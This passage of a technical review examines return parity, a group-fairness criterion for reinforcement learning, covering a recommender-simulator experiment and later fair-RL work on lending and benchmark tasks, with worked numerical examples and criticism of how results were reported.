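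Most users have rated only a small fraction of the items, so Chi and colleagues filled in the missing ratings by matrix factorization. This technique gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. The simulator scales ratings to between −1 and 1 and uses them as rewards. The state summarizes the user's history with the recommender, including the items shown, the ratings given and counts of good and bad ratings.

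To simulate a small minority, Zhao and his coauthors cut one group's data to a tenth. They trained on 80% of users and tested on the other 20%. The recommender started with no data on the test users, so each of them first received an item popular among the training users. An episode consisted of 32 recommendations without repeats.

The return gaps thus come partly from how the experiments were set up. Cutting one group's data creates an imbalance that was not in the original data, and popular items tend to reflect the larger group's taste. The gaps are also measured in predicted ratings, so they include any difference in how well matrix factorization fits the two groups, and they are not estimates of how satisfied men and women were with MovieLens.

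Book-Crossing has a further problem. Chi and colleagues describe its ratings as running from 0 to 10. But according to Netzschleuder's *BookCrossing ratings (2004)* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of network data, real ratings run from 1 to 10, and a 0 means that a user interacted with a book without rating it. If the simulator treats these zeros as ratings, it gives unrated books the lowest possible score. The description of the experiment does not mention removing the zeros.

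### Feedback with fixed ratings

Return parity is meant for systems whose decisions change people, but in this simulator each user has a fixed rating for every item, so a recommendation cannot change what a user likes. Only the recommender's information about the user and the set of items not yet shown change during an episode. Showing the same 32 items in a different order gives the same total reward before discounting.

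The simulator can therefore show whether a policy learns one group's tastes more slowly than another's, and whether early mistakes harm one group more over 32 steps. These are real sequential problems, especially for a minority with little data. But the simulator cannot show the gap in satisfaction between groups widening because recommendations change users' tastes or drive dissatisfied users away, or feedback like that in predictive policing.

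An earlier version of the simulator contained some feedback. Chen and colleagues found in MovieLens and Netflix data that people rate an item higher after a run of items they liked, and lower after a run they disliked, so they added a bonus for each consecutive good rating and a deduction for each consecutive bad one. *Interactive Recommender System via Knowledge Graph-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose simulator Chi and colleagues also follow, kept these adjustments as an option. Chi and colleagues cite both papers but describe the reward simply as the user's rating.

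By 2021, some simulators could model users whose preferences change. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for studying the social effects of recommenders, can shift a user's preferences after each choice. Its documentation describes this as key to studying effects such as polarization. But *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) found that most simulators built on language-model agents still give users fixed personas.

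Making a simulation more realistic brings its own risk, because someone has to specify how people change. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors in a model of users' responses can compound and lead to wrong conclusions about long-term welfare. Fixed ratings avoid that risk and make it easy to compare algorithms under identical conditions. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, argue that simulation is preferable to the other ways of evaluating a recommender without live users. Their argument supports using a simulator to compare two versions of DQN, but not to draw conclusions about long-term effects on real groups.

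### Results

Chi and colleagues compared plain DQN with the Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy versions at several alignment frequencies, and plotted the results averaged over five random seeds. In all three settings, more frequent alignment reduced both the return gap and the overall return. The maximum mean discrepancy version trained more stably than the Wasserstein version, with slightly higher returns and slightly larger gaps on average.

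In the abstract, Chi and colleagues describe the method as closing the gap "while maintaining the performance of policies", which is too favourable. Elsewhere in the paper, they report the loss of return plainly and list it as a limitation. They suggest it may arise when the best policies for the two groups lead to very different state visits.

They also tried constrained policy optimization, which maximises return while keeping another quantity below a limit, but its training did not converge. They suggest this is because the method is designed for quantities that depend only on the state and action, whereas the return gap keeps changing during training. The only baseline was therefore plain DQN, which does not try to reduce the gap.

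This makes the trade-off hard to judge, because much cruder interventions can also lower both the gap and the return. Suppose the two groups have returns of 20 and 16, and the system replaces a random half of all recommendations with items worth 0 on average. If nothing else changes, the returns fall to 10 and 8, and the gap halves from 4 to 2. Showing that alignment does better would require comparing the gaps at the same overall return. It would also have been natural to compare alignment with a penalty on the return gap itself, or with extra weight on the smaller group's data.

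For MovieLens by gender, Chi and colleagues also plotted the distance between the two groups' representations, which shrank as alignment became more frequent. In a two-dimensional projection, the groups overlapped more than under plain DQN. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method aligns state visits, in agreement with Theorem 3.1. But the algorithm directly minimises the distance between representations, so the plots show only that the optimisation worked. Testing whether state visits align would require the distance between the raw states, which they do not report.

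## How later work used and criticised return parity, 2022 to 2026

After 2022, researchers used the criterion of equal returns more than the alignment method, and looked for fair policies in other ways. Several argued that returns, or the rewards they are computed from, are the wrong thing to equalise.

### Fairness while the system learns

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same criterion as Chi and colleagues but does not cite them. Its "demographic fairness" requires the undiscounted returns of any two groups over a fixed number of steps to differ by at most ε. The main difference is that Chi and colleagues maximise the same reward that they equalise, whereas Satija and colleagues let the decision-maker maximise a reward of its own, as Wen and colleagues did.

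Satija and colleagues want the gap between groups' returns to stay within ε in every episode, even while the system is learning how people respond. This requires an initial policy whose gap is known to be smaller than ε. In their lending example, where a group's return is the number of loans it receives, the bank can start by lending to everyone.

The algorithm then estimates rewards and transitions from data. For each pair of groups, it raises one group's estimated rewards by a margin for uncertainty and lowers the other's. It allows only policies whose gap in returns stays within ε whichever group's rewards are raised. Suppose ε is 1 and a policy's estimated returns are 7 and 6.5, each uncertain by 0.4. The estimated gap is only 0.5, but the true gap could be as large as 7.4 − 6.1 = 1.3, so the algorithm rules the policy out for now. Until there is enough data to confirm that even the initial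 policy meets this requirement, the algorithm keeps running that policy to collect more.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, no episode exceeds the tolerance. The total reward lost relative to the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens as the initial policy's gap approaches ε, which leaves little room to experiment.

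These proofs cover problems with a finite number of states. For larger problems, Satija and colleagues adapt standard deep-learning methods, which satisfy the constraint only approximately. In one test, small simulated agents could take a short route through a narrow opening in a maze, while large agents had to take a longer one. The untrained policy already favoured the small agents, so there was no fair policy to start from. Both fair algorithms eventually brought the gap within the tolerance, but they delayed the small agents' progress until the large ones had learned to reach the goal.

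### Making the better-off group worse off

Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalise the better-off group to match the other. Suppose one policy gives two groups returns of 10 and 8, and another gives them 7 and 7. If the returns may differ by at most 1, only the second policy counts as fair, even though both groups do better under the first.

A decision-maker that cares only about the groups' returns and can choose a separate policy for each need only lower the first group's return to 9 and can leave the second at 8. But a bank that maximises its own profit may lower both returns to 7 if that is the most profitable fair option. Giving the decision-maker a separate reward can therefore make levelling down worse.

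One defence of parity is that groups often compete for a limited resource, so a loss for one can allow a gain for the other. This defence doesn't apply to the 2021 formulation, where each group has its own MDP and nothing taken from one group can be given to the other. Satija and colleagues suggest changing the environment instead, which in the maze could mean widening the narrow opening. They expect this to be much harder, because every change can make what the system has learned obsolete.

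Another option is to replace parity with a different goal. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) consider maximising the reward of the group that receives the least. Under this goal, rewards of 10 and 8 for two groups are better than 7 and 7, because the lower reward is 8 instead of 7. Rewards of 8.1 and 8.1 are better still, so the better-off group can still lose, but only if the worst-off group gains. A drawback is that the goal doesn't limit the gap between the groups, so 100 and 8 ranks no lower than 8 and 8.

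### Summed rates and pooled rates

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, object that adding up a group's rates step by step can hide bias. In their example, a bank receives loan applications from a blue group and a red group at two steps:

| Group | Approved at step 1 | Approved at step 2 | Sum of the two rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
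| Blue | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 100/101 |
| Red | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1/101 |

The two sums are equal, which suggests that the bank is fair. But the pooled rates differ by 99/101, because the bank approved almost every blue applicant and almost no red ones.

The sums are misleading because approving one red applicant adds 0.01 to the red group's sum at the first step but 1 at the second. If the bank gives its single red approval at the first step instead, the red group's sum falls from 1 to 0.01 and the difference rises from 0 to 0.99, even though the group still gets one loan out of 101 applications. A bank trying to minimise the summed difference therefore has a reason to turn red applicants away when many of them apply. Xu and colleagues call this "temporal discrimination".

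Xu and colleagues propose dividing each group's total supply, such as approved loans, by its total demand, such as applications. Standard reinforcement learning can't optimise this ratio directly because it is not a sum of rewards. But supply and demand are each sums, so the quotient rule gives the ratio's gradient in terms of quantities that standard methods can estimate. The algorithm then maximises return minus a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' ratios. They report that it consistently reached the lowest bias among the methods they compared.

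Their definition discounts both totals, which brings back a little of the problem. With γ = 0.9, an approval adds 1 to the supply at the first step but 0.9 at the second. This distortion is far smaller than the one caused by weights of 1/100 and 1.

The objection applies to return parity when the reward at each step is a rate for a whole group. In the policing example of Chi and colleagues, for instance, the reward is the share of predicted crimes that officers observe in a given period. Without discounting, a district where officers confirm 1 of 1 predictions in the first week and 0 of 100 in the second has the same return as a district where they confirm 0 of 1 in the first week and 100 of 100 in the second.

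The problem does not arise when each MDP follows one individual. In the 2021 experiments, every user received 32 recommendations, so a user's total before discounting was 32 times their average rating, and every user had the same weight. Return parity also doesn't require the reward to be a rate. If the reward is the number of loans approved at each step, the groups in the table have undiscounted returns of 100 and 1, which makes the bias clear. But counts are misleading when one group has many more applicants, and a pooled rate is then the better measure.

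In their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) also group return parity with criteria that add up unfairness over time, though they note that the reward can be adapted to different ideas of fairness. Their restatement of return parity leaves out the absolute value, so the printed version would allow the first group to be worse off by any amount.

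### Whose reward to equalise

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise Chi and colleagues for assuming that the decision-maker and the groups want the same thing. This assumption may roughly hold for a recommender that maximises user satisfaction, but it doesn't hold for a judge and a defendant, or for a bank and a borrower, who lose different amounts when a loan defaults.

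In one of their lending scenarios, repaying a loan raises the credit score of someone in the advantaged group by one point. In the disadvantaged group, repayment uses up so much of a borrower's savings that the score falls by one point. The bank earns the same from either loan, so if the reward is profit, the groups can have equal returns while one group's scores rise and the other's fall.

The definition of return parity permits a different choice of reward, so one could equalise credit scores instead. But the objective of Chi and colleagues would then maximise credit scores too and ignore profit. Blandin and Kash use three rewards and add them with adjustable weights:

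- the decision-maker's utility, such as profit
- the sum of the two groups' qualifications, such as their average credit scores
- a reward for reducing the accumulated difference between those qualifications

Giving the second and third rewards equal weight protects the disadvantaged group. Without discounting, and apart from constants, they add up to the sum of the groups' totals minus the gap between them, which is twice the smaller total. Totals of 10 and 8 score 18 − 2 = 16, while 7 and 7 score 14, so the method does not level down here. More generally, no policy earns more profit than the profit-maximising one, so another policy can match or beat its overall score only if the smaller total does not fall. The disadvantaged group therefore ends up no worse off than under pure profit maximisation. If the gap has three times the weight of the sum, the scores become 18 − 6 = 12 and 14, so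 levelling down again scores higher.

The method does not guarantee return parity. In the locked example, it leaves the gap at 10 because nothing can reduce it.

Blandin and Kash tested their method on a two-step lending problem. In the scenario with costly repayment, a constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues left both groups with lower scores than pure profit maximisation did. Several versions of the three-part reward raised both groups' scores. Maximising only the lower group's score also helped that group, but cost the lender much more.

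They also write that the approach of Chi and colleagues often lowers some groups' qualifications without wider benefits, but they did not run it themselves. Overall return fell in the 2021 experiments, which is consistent with this claim but does not establish it, because one group can gain even when overall return falls.

### Comparing rewards and transitions together

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, use a distance that depends on how states behave. For a given policy, the bisimulation distance between two states is

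difference in reward + γ × distance between the distributions of next states

The second term is a Wasserstein distance that uses the bisimulation distance itself to measure how far apart two next states are. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues extend the metric to state-group pairs and show that the difference in expected return between two such pairs is at most the distance between them.

In the locked example, group A's good state and group B's bad state differ by 1 in reward, and each leads back to itself. Their distance d satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d is 10, which equals the return gap. If the policy helps people in the bad state with probability one half, the two groups are in different states at the next step with probability one half. Then d = 1 + 0.45d, so d is about 1.8, which again equals the gap.

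The bisimulation distance depends on rewards and transitions, so it is still 10 if a network maps the good and bad states to the same point, whereas the distance that Chi and colleagues minimise falls to 0. If both locked states give a reward of 1, the difference between them is harmless and the bisimulation distance is 0, but the distance between state visits is still 1.

The bound can still be loose. Suppose γ = 0.9, and one group receives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while the other receives nothing now and 1/0.9 at the next step. Both returns are 1, but the distance is 1 + 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 2.

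Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use the metric without changing the learning algorithm. They add a correction to each group's rewards and adjust observations, such as an applicant's recorded credit score, until the groups look alike. They compare this to a government regulating banks. They report that the method outperformed strong baselines in simulated lending and college admissions.

They also write that the resulting policy is fair in the original MDP, but the bound does not guarantee this. In the locked example, a correction of 1 in group B's bad state makes the groups' visible rewards identical and reduces the distance to 0, but group B's real return is still 0.

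### Equal returns on several tasks

Song and colleagues require the return gap to stay within ε on each of several tasks, which have their own rewards. For example, a recommender might have to be fair in both clicks and long-term engagement. Their algorithm extends the cautious learning of Satija and colleagues to handle one constraint per task.

They tested it on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent starts at the left end of a row of seven states and tries to swim right. Two groups of agents had different transition probabilities. The first task rewarded reaching the last state, and the second rewarded swimming right past the third state. The new algorithm kept the gap between the groups small on both tasks. The algorithm of Satija and colleagues, trained on the first task, was about as fair on that task, but its gap clearly exceeded the tolerance on the second. Since the older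 algorithm had no constraint on the second task, the comparison shows that fairness on one task need not carry over to a similar one, but it is little evidence of which algorithm is better.

The result also points to an advantage of the 2021 theory. Its bound covers every reward function in the chosen class, so truly aligned behaviour would be fair on both RiverSwim tasks at once.

### Rewards that nobody observes

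All these methods assume that the system can measure the reward it equalises. But a lender that wants its decisions to be equally accurate for both groups never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equality among accepted people does not ensure equality in the whole population. For equal opportunity, the gap among accepted people is always zero, because all of them were accepted.

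Valdrighi and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes with a prediction model, which can introduce bias. Suppose a lender refuses half of group B, and the model's estimate of their repayment rate is 0.2 too low. The refusals then look more justified than they were, and the lender's measured accuracy for group B is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 too high. A true shortfall of 0.1 relative to the other group would go undetected. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true accuracy gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the difference between the groups' biases are each at most ω/2.

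### Equal states instead of equal rewards

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, contrast their criterion with that of Chi and colleagues. Jabbari and Wang require the groups' average scores, such as credit scores, to be within α of each other after the decisions. Two groups could receive the same number of loans and still violate this criterion if their average credit scores drifted apart by more than α. However, the criterion depends only on the final scores, so it could be met even if one group had received far fewer loans but caught up at the end.

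Jabbari and Wang use the price of fairness, the largest share of the decision-maker's best possible utility that the constraint can take away. With a single step, this price approaches 1 as α approaches 0. To see why, suppose two groups have the same average score but only group A includes people worth lending to. Each good loan raises A's average, so a strict limit on the gap between the averages rules out nearly all of them. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be this high even when the two groups' score distributions are almost identical, provided the lender never makes loans that are expected both to lose money and to lower scores.

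Over many steps, the lender can give up little or no profit. It lends to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people it expects to lose money on at first. Their scores climb towards the maximum, where lending to them becomes profitable, and the early losses matter less and less.

The theorems need strong assumptions, though. One requires that the people the lender selects be very unlikely to default, and the price is then roughly their chance of default. The other allows several loans before each change in score and gives a price of zero, but it assumes that a loan raises the expected score at every score level. Both also rely on a maximum score, which lets the group that is behind catch up.

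In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, the investment policy reduced the gap. It also earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that limited the gap at each step. The simulation did not satisfy all the assumptions of the first theorem, so the effect may hold more generally than the proofs show.

### Equal wealth in a simulated loan market

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which people also change how often they apply. Repaid loans make borrowers wealthier, and both wealth and past approvals lead a group to apply more. The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting data based on a standard income dataset. A learning algorithm that takes these reactions into account gave the following results, averaged over ten runs:

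| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 |

With the penalty on wealth, the gap nearly closed and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. The penalty on approvals achieved little because the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at equal rates, which left nothing to penalise. Men still applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person.

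The averages may understate the typical gap, because gaps in opposite directions seem to cancel. For another objective, Palit and colleagues report a mean gap of 207.9 with a standard deviation of 1,328.7, which is too large for ten non-negative numbers with that mean. For the wealth penalty, the reported spread of 82.1 still implies a typical gap of less than 100, so the main result stands. That result depends on the learning algorithm, since a standard algorithm with the same penalty left a gap of 745 and earned only 0.37 million.

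Equal wealth differs from equal return because wealth includes what people had at the start, while a return counts only the rewards received afterwards. If two groups start with 30 and 20 and each gains 10, their undiscounted returns are equal but their wealth is 40 and 30. To end with equal wealth, the poorer group would have to gain 20. In this simulation the distinction mattered little, because under the wealth penalty men's wealth grew only about 4.5% more than women's. A lender that equalised gains in wealth, which is return parity with those gains as the reward, would probably have done about as well.

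The experiments by Palit and colleagues, Satija and colleagues, Blandin and Kash, and Jabbari and Wang did not include the alignment method, so they do not show how it would perform against the alternatives.
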